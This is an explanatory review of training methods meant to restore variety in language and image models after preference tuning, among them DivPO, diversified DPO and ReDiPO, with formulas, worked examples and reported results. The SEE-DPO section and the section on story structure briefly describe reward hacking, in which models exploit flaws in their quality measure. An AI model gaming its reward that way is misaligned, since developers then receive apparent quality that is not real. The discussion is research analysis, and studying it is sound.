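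In a blind comparison, 20 graduate students and researchers each judged five pairs of image sets, with one set in each pair from Perc-EC and the other from ordinary GRPO. They found the Perc-EC set more varied in 82% of judgements and the GRPO set more varied in 8%. On quality, 38% of judgements favoured Perc-EC and 43% favoured GRPO. A separate experiment trained another model, SD3.5-M, with rule-based rewards for details such as the number and position of objects. Its score rose from 0.63 before training to 0.95 with ordinary GRPO and 0.97 with Perc-EC. These scores measure accuracy and do not show whether the images became more varied.

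Entropy does not stay constant in text, because a language model's network sets the whole distribution over the next token and training can change it, as Cui and colleagues' experiments show. But in text too, randomness at each step is different from variety in the finished product. Training could replace an even choice between two plots with an even choice between two synonyms and leave entropy unchanged, just as the elephant and combat-sport models had equal entropy. A text version of perceptual entropy would have to measure meaning, probably by comparing complete answers, because a single token seldom shows where a story is going.

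### SEE-DPO

Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2025) report better results with a more conventional entropy term in *SEE-DPO*. They trained diffusion models, which also build images from noise step by step, on human preferences with variants of DPO. During long training, these models tend towards reward hacking, exploiting flaws in the measure of quality instead of producing better images. They report that adding a term for the model's own entropy reduced reward hacking, stabilised training and made images better and more varied.

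This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that a bonus on step entropy has no useful effect. The algorithm may explain the difference. In a DPO-style loss such as SPL's, an entropy term changes which pairs training emphasises and how far the model moves, and it can do so even if the entropy of each step is constant. The benefit that Shekhar and colleagues report could therefore come from gentler training on the preference pairs, without any increase in randomness.

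## DivPO: choosing the rare good answer over the common bad one

Early in training, the SPL loss gives extra weight to pairs in which annotators happened to prefer the less predictable answer. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds such pairs on purpose and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

Developers often make preference pairs without annotators by sampling several answers from the model, scoring them with a reward model, and marking the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. The other answers go unused, even if some are almost as good as the chosen one. Lanchantin and colleagues want good answers to be more likely than bad ones, and all good answers to be about equally likely.

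### How DivPO builds a pair

For each prompt, the procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes N answers.
2. A reward model gives each answer a score s.
3. The answers near the top of the range of scores form a high group, and those near the bottom form a low group. The threshold ρ sets the width of both:
   high group: s ≥ s_max − ρ · (s_max − s_min)
   low group: s ≤ s_min + ρ · (s_max − s_min)
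4. The most unusual answer in the high group becomes the chosen answer, and the least unusual answer in the low group becomes the rejected one.
5. The model trains on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss, with β at 0.1.

At ρ = 0, DivPO pairs the best answer with the worst, as in DPO. At ρ = 0.5, every answer belongs to one of the groups.

Step 4 needs a diversity criterion, and Lanchantin and colleagues tried three. The simplest is model probability, which counts an answer as unusual if the model gives it a low probability. Word frequency averages how often each word of an answer occurs in the group, so answers whose words appear in few others count as unusual. For the third criterion, they showed the group to a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, and asked it to pick the most unique answer based on things like rare words and phrase structure. They used a matching prompt to find the least unique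 answer in the low group.

Suppose a model suggests nine titles for a story about a lighthouse, with scores from 1 to 9. If ρ is 0.3, the high group contains the titles that score at least 9 − 0.3 · 8 = 6.6, and the low group contains those that score at most 3.4.

| Title | Score | Log-probability | Average word frequency in group | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Keeper | 9.0 | −4 | 2.67 | high |
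| The Last Light | 8.4 | −3 | 2.67 | high |
| Salt and Rope | 7.6 | −12 | 1.00 | high |
| Who Lit the Lamp? | 7.0 | −10 | 1.75 | high |
| The Last Palimpsest | 6.8 | −16 | 2.67 | high |
| Light on the Water | 5.0 | −8 | | neither |
| A Tall Building | 3.0 | −13 | 1.00 | low |
| The Lighthouse | 2.0 | −2 | 2.00 | low |
| The Lighthouse Story | 1.0 | −6 | 1.67 | low |

DPO would train on "The Last Keeper" against "The Lighthouse Story". DivPO rejects "The Lighthouse" whether it measures diversity by model probability or word frequency, but the criterion changes which title it chooses, and therefore what kind of variety the model learns. With model probability, it chooses "The Last Palimpsest", which follows the same pattern as two other titles and is improbable only because of one odd word. With word frequency, it chooses "Salt and Rope". A language model judge might choose "Who Lit the Lamp?",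 the only question in the group.

### Random personas

In the first experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a random persona in JSON, with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. More than 10% of the personas were called Astrid. Raising the sampling temperature spread the names more evenly, but quality fell sharply.

The reward was 1 for a valid JSON object with all three attributes and nothing else, and 0 for any other output. Valid answers therefore all tied, so a reward threshold could not divide them into two groups. Lanchantin and colleagues instead drew both the chosen and the rejected answer from the full set of valid answers, pairing a rare persona as chosen with a common one as rejected. For the word-frequency criterion, they picked one of the three attributes at random and compared how often its values occurred.

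Such pairs carry no information about the format, since both answers satisfy it. To limit the loss of quality during training, Lanchantin and colleagues added pairs in which a random valid output was preferred to a random invalid one. Their DPO baseline trained only on pairs of one valid and one invalid output.

They then drew 10,000 outputs from each model and, for each attribute, divided the number of different values by the number of valid outputs. Averaged over the three attributes, this ratio was 24.07% for the starting model, 8.54% for DPO and 54.14% for DivPO with the word-frequency criterion. Both trained models used online training, in which the model keeps generating fresh answers. The "45.6%" improvement over DPO in the paper's abstract is a difference in percentage points. DivPO's figure is more than six times DPO's and a little over twice the starting model's.

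These shares are not quite comparable, because only 45.51% of the starting model's outputs were valid. Its share is therefore based on about 4,551 personas, and repeats become more common as a sample grows. A model that picked evenly from 2,000 names would score 39% on 4,551 draws and 20% on 10,000. If training made more outputs valid, the comparison may understate DivPO's gain over the starting model and overstate DPO's loss. DPO's loss is still real, since the starting model's valid outputs contained about 1,095 different values per attribute on average, and DPO's share corresponds to at most 854, even if all 10,000 of its outputs were valid.

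DPO reduced variety even though the reward never favoured one valid persona over another. GX-Chen and colleagues stress a formula under which answers with equal rewards should keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. The training process must therefore have caused the narrowing, perhaps through the random drift that Huang and colleagues describe in models trained on their own samples. DivPO works against any such drift. It also made the most frequent names, cities and occupations more evenly distributed, so the higher count did not come only from more rare values.

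### Why fresh answers help

In offline training, the starting model generates all the answers once and the pairs stay fixed. Online training repeats the five steps throughout, using the current model's answers to each batch of prompts. Persona diversity was up to 9.14 percentage points higher with online DivPO than with offline DivPO. But with DPO, online training lost more variety than offline training.

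One likely reason is that fixed pairs keep favoring the same answer even after it has become common. Suppose the starting model generates "Astrid" 10% of the time and "Zora" 1% of the time, and "Zora" is preferred in every pair between them. By the time training has made the two names equally likely, the DPO loss on such a pair has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.585. Training therefore continues to raise the probability of "Zora" relative to "Astrid", and "Zora" can become the overused name instead. In online training, "Zora" would start to be rejected once it became the more common name, so the two probabilities would stay close to equal.

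Ordinary online DPO has no such correction. As the model's answers become more alike, so do the samples from which the next pairs come.

The experiment does not isolate this effect, because the models trained for different lengths of time. Lanchantin and colleagues selected a version of each model by checking every 50 steps how many outputs were valid. With the word-frequency criterion, they selected the online model at step 350 and the offline one at step 100. They found online training more stable and suspect that offline training saturated quickly because the task has only one prompt. Online training also takes more compute, since the model must generate new answers throughout training for the reward model to score.

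### Five words for a story

The second task had many prompts and no automatic test of quality. Lanchantin and colleagues asked the model for five words that could appear in a story with a given title, using 5,000 titles for training and 1,000 for testing. They trained only offline, sampling 100 answers per training title and scoring them with ArmoRM, a published reward model.

For each test title, they drew 16 answers and counted the different words, out of a possible 80. The starting model averaged 47.8 and DPO 31.1. They also measured the win rate, which is how often an answer scored higher than the starting model's. DPO's win rate was 83.5%. Each cell in the table gives DivPO's number of different words, then its win rate in percent.

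| ρ | Model probability | Word frequency | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.3 / 84.1 | 34.9 / 84.7 | 31.4 / 79.1 |
| 0.2 | 44.4 / 75.9 | 43.0 / 79.1 | 36.7 / 78.6 |
| 0.3 | 54.3 / 67.7 | 43.7 / 72.3 | 42.3 / 71.7 |
| 0.4 | 64.6 / 53.7 | 45.6 / 68.8 | 48.8 / 60.0 |
| 0.5 | 72.1 / 39.7 | 55.3 / 55.0 | 56.9 / 48.2 |

In the headline result, DivPO with model probability at ρ = 0.3 produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO and 13.6% more than the starting model. For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO's answers repeatedly used "witness", "global" and "perspective", while DivPO's used almost twice as many distinct words with a similar average score.

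Lanchantin and colleagues report that DivPO's average ArmoRM score was 6.4% lower than DPO's. The drop in win rate, almost 16 points, is more concerning. They also report that quality was 39.6% higher than the starting model's, but this average is hard to interpret because they gave a score of zero to any answer that did not have exactly five words, and the starting model probably broke this rule often. That would explain why DivPO at ρ = 0.5 had a higher average score than the starting model but beat it only 39.7% of the time. Part of the gain in quality therefore probably comes from following the five-word rule more often.

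Model probability gave the best trade-off between diversity and win rate at high values of ρ. At ρ = 0.4 it produced 64.6 different words with a win rate of 53.7%, whereas word frequency at ρ = 0.5 produced 55.3 with a win rate of 55.0%. This is slightly surprising, since the word-frequency criterion is closer to what the test measures.

Small differences between settings are weak evidence. At ρ = 0.01, DivPO trains on almost the same pairs as DPO, yet its three criteria gave 25.9 to 28.0 different words, compared with 31.1 for DPO.

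To see whether varied keywords lead to varied stories, Lanchantin and colleagues gave each model's keywords to the starting model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each set. Sixteen stories written from DivPO's keywords at ρ = 0.3 contained 814 different words, compared with 708 for DPO's keywords and 766 for the starting model's own. DivPO's advantage over DPO thus shrank from 74.6% in the keywords to 15% in the stories. The starting model wrote all the stories, so this experiment doesn't show whether a DivPO model would itself write more varied ones.

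### General requests, and two baselines

For their broadest test, Lanchantin and colleagues trained models for 500 steps on 10,000 real user requests from the WildChat dataset, using 32 answers per request and the model-probability criterion. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The table shows the number of different words in 32 answers to a prompt, the estimated sequence entropy, the win rates with and without length control in percent, and the average length in characters.

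| Model | Different words | Entropy | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,393.0 | 315.7 | 23.56 | 25.19 | 2,643 |
| DPO | 994.7 | 127.0 | 41.30 | 38.83 | 1,915 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.10 | 1,181.3 | 202.2 | 42.68 | 41.99 | 1,978 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.20 | 1,177.5 | 189.0 | 44.07 | 39.66 | 1,835 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.30 | 1,326.6 | 242.6 | 41.70 | 41.41 | 1,985 |
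| DivPO, ρ = 0.40 | 1,454.6 | 284.1 | 42.29 | 42.50 | 2,138 |

At ρ = 0.40, DivPO's answers contained 46.2% more distinct words than DPO's, but only 4.4% more than the starting model's. Most of the gain over DPO is variety that DPO removed and DivPO kept. The starting model still had higher entropy than DivPO. But both measures tend to be higher for longer texts, and DivPO's answers were 19% shorter than the starting model's, so they were more varied for their length.

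The reported 2.4% gain in win rate is also relative to DPO. It is a rise of about one percentage point in length-controlled win rate, from 41.30% to 42.29%, which is too small to mean much when the ordinary win rates have standard errors of about 1.4 points. The ordinary win rate rose by 3.7 points, just under two standard errors of the difference. DPO alone accounts for 17.7 of the 18.7 points gained in length-controlled win rate over the starting model.

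All four settings still scored at least as well as DPO on both win rates, whereas quality on the keyword task fell steadily as ρ rose. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the model gives better answers because it learns from a wider range of good ones. The choice of judge may also matter. On the keyword task, ArmoRM both selected the training pairs and judged the results, which favours a method that always trains on ArmoRM's top answer. AlpacaEval used an independent judge, which might not share ArmoRM's biases.

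### What the threshold protects

The threshold keeps rarity from outweighing a large difference in reward. The two groups are defined so that the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one by at least (1 − 2ρ) times the range of scores. The guaranteed gap is 80% of the range at ρ = 0.1, 40% at ρ = 0.3 and 20% at ρ = 0.4. At ρ = 0.5 it is zero, and on AlpacaEval that setting also made answers much longer.

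The threshold depends only on the other answers in the pool, so it does not set a minimum standard. If all the titles for the lighthouse story were poor, the high group would still contain the best of them. A single terrible answer also widens the score range of both groups. If a string of gibberish with a score of −15 were added to the nine titles, the high group would start at 9 − 0.3 · 24 = 1.8 and include every title except "The Lighthouse Story". "A Tall Building" would then tie with "Salt and Rope" as the most unusual title by word frequency, so it could be chosen.

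The same ρ also has a stronger effect in a larger pool. If scores follow a bell curve, the high group at ρ = 0.4 would contain about 6 of 16 answers or about 20 of 64, and the oddest of 20 is usually odder than the oddest of 6. When Lanchantin and colleagues raised N from 16 to 64 at this setting, the number of different words rose from 1,608 to 1,966, but the average ArmoRM score fell from 0.176 to 0.144, while DPO's stayed at about 0.18. They conclude that high values of ρ work better with small pools, so a developer who changes N would have to tune ρ again.

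A more basic weakness is that the groups depend on the reward model's accuracy. ArmoRM did not penalise answers with the wrong number of words, so Lanchantin and colleagues had to set those scores to zero themselves. DivPO can magnify such errors. If one of 20 answers in the high group is bad but was scored high by mistake, a random choice would pick it 5% of the time. DivPO would pick it every time if its fault also made it the most unusual answer in the group.

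The threshold also doesn't control for properties that both the quality score and the diversity criterion favor, such as brevity. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose et al., 2025) applied DivPO to short stories and kept the 3,000 pairs with the largest difference in entropy. The chosen stories were on average 49.9 words shorter than the rejected ones. Both ArmoRM's scores and the entropy measure tended to be higher for shorter texts, so neither step offset the other's bias. Selecting the most extreme pairs probably made the gap larger than it would be in ordinary use.

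### Tests by other teams

Deshpande and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on these story pairs and then tested it on the persona task. Among 100 personas, 61% of the first names were distinct, down from 65% before training, and the shares of distinct cities and occupations each fell by two points. With so few samples, these differences could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that the large gain in the original persona experiment depended on training with personas, and that training for variety on one task doesn't automatically increase it on another.

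*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Lanchantin co-wrote, compares DivPO with GRPO and includes a measure of diversity based on meaning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 WildChat prompts with a different reward model. DivPO can't be added to GRPO, which doesn't train on pairs, and Lanchantin and colleagues call this the method's main limitation. The table gives three measures: distinct_k from NoveltyBench, the share of distinct four-word sequences, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

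| Model | distinct_k | Different four-word runs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 94.1% | 43.5% |

DivPO kept 82% of the starting model's distinct answers and GRPO only 39%, but GRPO's win rate was about 5 points higher. The measure of wording barely changed, and DivPO even scored slightly above the starting model on it while giving fewer meaningfully different answers. DivPO's small advantage over the starting model in the original AlpacaEval experiment was also measured by counting words, so it may not reflect a wider range of ideas. In a later rerun on three models, *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) found that DivPO changed distinct_k by 0%, −6% and −4%.

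## Weighting unusual stories more heavily in creative writing

DivPO takes two answers from each pool and discards the rest, which is acceptable when a model writes the answers but wasteful when people do. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) instead change how much the model learns from each pair. Their method, diversified DPO, multiplies a pair's loss by the chosen story's deviation, a measure of how much that story differs from others on the same prompt.

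### How deviation becomes a weight

To measure deviation, Chung and colleagues average a story's embedding distance from the other stories on the prompt. They use two embedding networks, one for meaning and one for style. The style network places texts close together if the same person might have written them. They then convert the distances into weights:

1. Within each prompt, they rescale the distances d so that the least unusual story gets 0 and the most unusual gets 1:
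   δ = (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)
2. To count both meaning and style, they take the square root of the product of the two scores.
3. They scale the scores so that they add up to the number of stories on the prompt, which makes the average weight 1.

The loss for one pair is

−δ(chosen) · log σ( r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected) ).

Suppose six people write a story about a dog on the moon, and only meaning counts. The distances and votes here are invented.

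| Story | Votes | Average distance | Rescaled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog explores a crater | 95 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| The dog waits for its owner | 80 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Letters from the dog's lawyer | 70 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.5 |
| The dog chases a rover | 20 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The dog explores a cave | 15 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| The moon describes the dog | 10 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

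Suppose the developer pairs the crater with the cave, the waiting dog with the rover, and the lawyer's letters with the moon's description. In each pair, the story with more votes is the chosen one. DPO weights all three pairs equally. Diversified DPO gives the lawyer's pair twice the weight of the waiting dog's, and gives no weight to the crater's pair, which contains the most popular story.

With ρ at 0.3 and votes as scores, DivPO would train on a single pair, with the lawyer's letters as the chosen story and the cave, a common story, as the rejected one. In Diversified DPO, the weight on a pair doesn't depend on how unusual the rejected story is. Training therefore lowers the probability of the moon's description with a weight of 2.5, even though it is the second most unusual of the six stories.

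The weighting also changes the target of training if readers disagree. Suppose a share p of readers prefers story 1 to story 2. The weighted loss is lowest when

r̂(x, 1) − r̂(x, 2) = log( p / (1 − p) ) + log( δ₁ / δ₂ ).

Without the weights, only the first term would remain, so the weights have the same effect as adding log δ to each story's reward. If readers are evenly split, story 1 has twice the weight of story 2, and β is 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the odds of story 1 by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In theory, the method can therefore strongly favour one of two equally good stories. Chung and colleagues put each story in only one pair, so a model could approach this optimum only by generalising across prompts. If all readers agree about a pair, the weight affects only how fast the model learns from it.

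Chung and colleagues apply the same idea to odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines imitation of the chosen answers with a preference term and needs no reference model:

−δ(chosen) · [ log π(chosen) + λ · log σ( log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected) ) ]

The odds of an answer are π / (1 − π). Chung and colleagues set λ to 0.25. Because the weight applies to both terms, the model also imitates unusual stories more strongly. They also tried PPO, but their early trials on these stories did not succeed.

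### Training on stories from Reddit

The training data came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post prompts and others reply with stories. Chung and colleagues used 421,330 stories, averaging about 500 words, on 95,805 prompts. They used readers' votes to measure quality and, where possible, paired stories that differed by at least five votes. Votes are a noisy signal because a decent story can go unnoticed. The median score was 2 and the highest was 23,079.

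The median prompt had two stories and none had fewer, so at least half of the prompts had exactly two. Two stories are equally far from each other, so each gets a weight of 1 and the loss reduces to ordinary DPO. These prompts, which held roughly a quarter to a third of the stories, therefore provided no diversity signal.

Chung and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For DPO and diversified DPO, they first fine-tuned the models on the stories. Each trained model then wrote four stories for each of 1,000 held-out prompts. A reward model fitted to Reddit votes scored quality, though its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the real votes. Chung and colleagues measured variety as embedding distance, using the same two networks that had set the training weights.

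In Chung and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and other instruction-tuned models scored high on quality but low on variety. GPT-4o's stories remained less varied than those of the models trained on Reddit stories, even when the prompt showed its earlier stories and asked for something very different. Plain DPO on the Reddit stories was enough to give more variety than any of the instruction-tuned models, which Chung and colleagues think may be due to the range of stories in the data.

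Diversified DPO increased variety further, in meaning when the weights were based on meaning and in style when they were based on style. Quality was lower than DPO's in two of the six versions and equal or higher in the other four. The best version, a Llama model with weights based on both, was nearly as varied in meaning as the human stories and slightly less varied in style. It scored slightly lower on quality than GPT-4o prompted for variety.

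Human evaluation was important because the training weights and the test used the same embeddings. Five of the paper's authors compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. Three of them judged each comparison, and the majority decided. Each cell in the table gives the share of comparisons won by diversified DPO, followed by the share won by the other model.

| Compared with | Contains the best story | More varied set |
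|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% / 24% | 100% / 0% |
| DPO | 50% / 34% | 62% / 26% |

The comparison with DPO is the better test of the weighting, since both models learned from the same stories. The difference in quality was not statistically significant. The difference in variety was significant, but the judges' agreement about it was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The judges also read summaries, so the results are about the plots and are weak evidence about the prose.

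Some of the added variety may come from stories that stray from the prompt. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," three of GPT-4o's four stories were about a new king or an heir afraid of the throne. Diversified DPO produced stories about a president who can't bring himself to take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a bear prince facing an arranged marriage. The one-sentence summaries of the storm and diving stories mention no king, and embedding distance doesn't penalise a story for ignoring its prompt.

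Chung and colleagues also compared diversified DPO, their method, with DivPO while limiting the number of stories per prompt. Diversified DPO produced more variety than DPO or DivPO, while DivPO tended to score slightly higher for quality. With at most four stories per prompt, however, diversified DPO's quality dropped. Chung and colleagues suspected that zero weights were the cause. Four stories make two pairs, and at least one of the four normally has a weight of zero. If that story is the chosen one half the time, at least a quarter of such pairs contribute nothing to training. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 brought quality back to DPO's level, and training on the highest-rated stories raised it above that level. Both changes reduced variety somewhat, but it remained higher than with DPO or DivPO.

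### Creative Preference Optimization: four signals in one weight

Difference from other answers is only one part of creativity. Psychologists usually also expect a creative idea to be new, surprising and good. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, therefore weight each pair by four scores for the chosen answer:

weight = λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality

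They rescale every score to run from 0 to 1. Diversity is an answer's average embedding distance from the other chosen answers to the same prompt, as in diversified DPO. Novelty is the absolute difference between how far apart in meaning the answer's words are and the same measure for all the chosen answers together. Surprise is the answer's perplexity under Gemma 2 27B, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. Quality is the answer's score from a published reward model.

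These scores can conflict. The surprise score does not depend on the other answers to a prompt, so an improbable idea would still score highly even if a model gave it every time. The novelty score rates an answer whose words are unusually closely related as highly as one whose words are unusually scattered.

Ismayilzada and colleagues built MuCE, a dataset with more than 200,000 human responses from over 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as thinking of unusual uses for an object. At least two raters scored each response for creativity. The team made 42,058 preference pairs from the English part of the dataset, with the more creative response as the chosen one, and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct.

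Models trained with one added signal scored highest on that signal's measure, without a considerable drop in quality. Adding the quality signal as well raised quality but lowered the other measure. The tests of novelty, diversity and surprise used the same formulas as the training weights. Plain DPO on the same pairs already outperformed GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash in these tests, so much of the benefit came from preference data that favoured creative answers.

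For most measures, a coefficient of 0.5 gave the largest gain, and raising it further, up to 2, added little or nothing. This plateau is not surprising if only one coefficient is above zero, because raising it multiplies every pair's loss by the same factor and leaves the pairs' relative importance unchanged.

In a blind test, people compared the creativity of sentence completions from five versions of the method and four baselines. The version with novelty, diversity and surprise beat every baseline, and the version that also included quality did slightly worse. The test had 320 comparisons, or about 16 per version-baseline pair, which is too few to rank the versions reliably. On NoveltyBench, the models trained with the method gave more novel answers than all the baselines, but the supervised fine-tuned model scored higher for quality.

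Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even when not prompted to. They did not measure how often this happened. MuCE includes tests of malevolent creativity, which reward harmful ideas, so both the data and the weighting could be responsible.

### Diversified DPO on an aligned model

Chung and colleagues could not have seen a loss of safety training, because they started from base models and tested only stories. Samuel and colleagues later ran diversified DPO on Qwen3 4B, a model already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They compared diversified DPO with their own method, ReDiPO, which matches answers for quality before it rewards difference. They trained with both methods for the same number of steps on the same 5,500 prompts from Chung and colleagues' training data.

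In the table, distinct_k is out of ten samples, and IFEval is the share of prompts for which the model met every requirement. Higher is better except for the attack success rate. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from a single training run per method.

| Measure | Base model | Starting model | Diversified DPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distinct_k | 8.78 | 2.56 | 6.83 ± 0.53 | 5.88 ± 0.42 |
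| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.48 | 7.45 | 5.29 ± 0.50 | 7.38 ± 0.34 |
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.817 | 0.566 ± 0.043 | 0.817 ± 0.033 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.195 | 0.288 | 0.198 ± 0.015 | 0.287 ± 0.021 |
| Attack success rate | 0.413 | 0.042 | 0.296 ± 0.058 | 0.075 ± 0.031 |

Diversified DPO produced the most variety, but the model carried out about seven times as many harmful requests as before. Its scores moved towards the base model's on every measure, covering 69% of the distance in distinct_k, 68% in attack success rate and 54% in IFEval. Its MT-Bench and Arena-Hard scores ended close to the base model's. The training seems to have recovered variety largely by undoing earlier post-training, including the parts that a developer would want to keep.

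This doesn't show that the weighting caused the damage. The diversified DPO model learned from stories people wrote for Reddit, whereas the ReDiPO model learned from answers that Qwen models generated and Samuel and colleagues filtered for safety and instruction-following. Reddit votes don't measure whether an assistant should have written a story, and both the chosen and the rejected stories differ from an assistant's usual style. Training a model with plain DPO on the same stories would have separated the effect of the weighting from that of the data, but Samuel and colleagues did not do this.

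The data seem the more likely cause. If the 5,500 prompts resembled the full dataset, at least half of them had only two stories, for which diversified DPO is identical to DPO. DPO itself is a less likely cause. When Samuel and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 4B on model-generated answers to other prompts, the attack success rate rose only from 0.042 to 0.063, and the IFEval score hardly changed. The weighting could still have made matters worse, since it favours the stories that differ most from the rest, and some of those may differ because they ignore the prompt.

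The same doubt applies to the gain in variety. The distinct_k of 6.83 may come more from the human stories than from the weights, since plain DPO on such stories also produced varied output in the original experiments.

Two later methods for creative writing also depend on the source of the text. *DivLM*, the method in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), starts with further pretraining on varied creative writing and then uses reinforcement learning. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) teach a model to insert markers before passages that are closer to a base model's writing. Annotators rated this model's output more creative than that of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases.

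### Emotional arcs and openings

A model that scores well on embedding distance may still build its stories in the same way. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that preference tuning tended to increase variety of wording and sentence structure in creative writing, although it reduced both in programming. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) follows one family of models from the base version through three stages of post-training and describes a loss of thematic, emotional and stylistic variation in their fiction.

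*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines two patterns in how stories are built, the emotional arc (how the mood changes from beginning to end) and the type of opening (such as a line of dialogue or a description of a place). Diversity in both collapsed even when training used techniques meant to preserve it. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is a form of reward hacking, in which training exploits and amplifies preferences that are only implicit in the data.

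DPO can turn a small preference among readers into a large imbalance in what the model writes. If readers prefer a dialogue opening 60% of the time when two stories are otherwise alike, a model at DPO's optimum would produce the dialogue opening over the alternative by about 58 to 1, with β at 0.1 and a neutral reference model. Diversified DPO would counteract this only if stories with dialogue openings were also closer together in the embeddings, which they may not be, because the first line is a small part of a 500-word story.

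A developer could add the type of opening to the deviation score, but this would protect variety only in the features someone had thought to measure. Four stories about a president, a storm, a diver and a bear prince could count as highly varied even if each began with a line of dialogue and moved from fear to acceptance.

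## ReDiPO: matching quality before rewarding difference

DivPO and diversified DPO can favour an unusual answer only if the pool contains it. Developers often fill the pool by sampling from the model they want to train, so it will probably lack any answer that earlier post-training made very rare. Samuel and colleagues designed ReDiPO to supply such answers from the base model, which has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions.

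The paper's examples show how narrow a pool of responses can be. When asked ten times to name a style of combat sport, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave boxing eight times and karate and judo once each. When asked to invent a monster for a game about a child lost underground, Qwen3 4B used six names in ten answers, including Hollow Echo and Glimmermaw, and traced nearly every creature to a lost or lonely child. The base model's monsters included a serpent with amethyst scales, a lich and a relic of forgotten technology.

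Suppose an instruct model gives a certain answer once in a thousand samples, and the base model gives it once in twenty. The chance of seeing that answer at least once in 16 samples is 1.6% for the instruct model (1 − 0.999¹⁶) and 56% for the base model (1 − 0.95¹⁶). *BARE* (2025) found a similar gap in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. In 500 samples, the instruct model covered 14 of 20 newsgroup topics and the base model covered 19.

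The instruct model may still be able to produce the other answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) prompted a Llama 8B model to give all the answers it could to simple questions. The model covered 48% of the possible answers with up to ten attempts and 92% with up to a hundred. Post-training therefore seems to preserve much of the knowledge but make many of the answers unlikely to appear when a user wants only one. ReDiPO is meant for that situation.

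### How ReDiPO builds its pairs

Samuel and colleagues took 5,535 brainstorming, creative writing and open-question prompts from Dolly-15k, a public instruction dataset. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the instruct model.

Base models often ignore the request or write in a style unlike an assistant's, so the instruct model rewrites each base answer in its own words. It is instructed to keep the topic, stance and facts and to add nothing unrelated. Without this step, DPO might train the model to copy the base model's rough style along with its unusual content. The README in the published *ReDiPO* code describes a lighter procedure, which fixes truncation and punctuation and removes base answers clearly worse than the instruct model's.

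One member of the team checked 30 rewrites per model. The rewrite fully kept the topic in 24 cases for Llama, 21 for Olmo and 15 for Qwen. Including partial matches, the counts were 26, 28 and 21. Samuel and colleagues attribute Qwen's low figure largely to empty or incoherent base outputs. In those cases the instruct model presumably wrote its own answer, so the pool contained fewer real base answers than its label indicates.

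A small GPT-5.4 model first filters out the answers it judges unsafe, which were 1% to 2% of the total. A reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) then scores how well each remaining answer follows the prompt. A second filter removes any answer that scores below 85% of the instruct model's average on the same prompt, which was the case for between 48% and 59% of the remaining answers.

A percentage cutoff is an odd choice for scores that have no natural zero. If the instruct answers average 20, the cutoff is 17 and somewhat weaker answers pass, but if they average −2, the cutoff is −1.7 and even an average answer fails. ReDiPO then drops any prompt with fewer than ten answers left, or fewer than two from the base model. For Llama, this removed 65% of the prompts and left 1,925.

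Each surviving answer y then gets a diversity score:

D(y) = 1 − max cos( E(y), E(y′) ), over all other answers y′ to the prompt

E(y) is the answer's embedding, from an OpenAI network. The score depends only on the most similar other answer, so a single near-duplicate brings it close to zero. Chung and colleagues instead average the distance to all the other answers. If the pool has twenty answers about boxing, two about wrestling and one about judo, the two wrestling answers may score as low as the boxing ones, while the judo answer scores high.

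ReDiPO then considers every pair of answers whose rewards R are close enough:

|R(y₁) − R(y₂)| ≤ ε, with ε = 6

In each pair, the answer with the higher D is the chosen one. For each prompt, Samuel and colleagues rank these pairs by the difference in D, limit each answer to 16 pairs, and keep the top 25%. Suppose two boxing answers have a D of 0.03, a judo answer has 0.17 and a wrestling answer has 0.28, and all four have similar rewards. The largest difference is between wrestling and boxing, so the model would learn to prefer wrestling.

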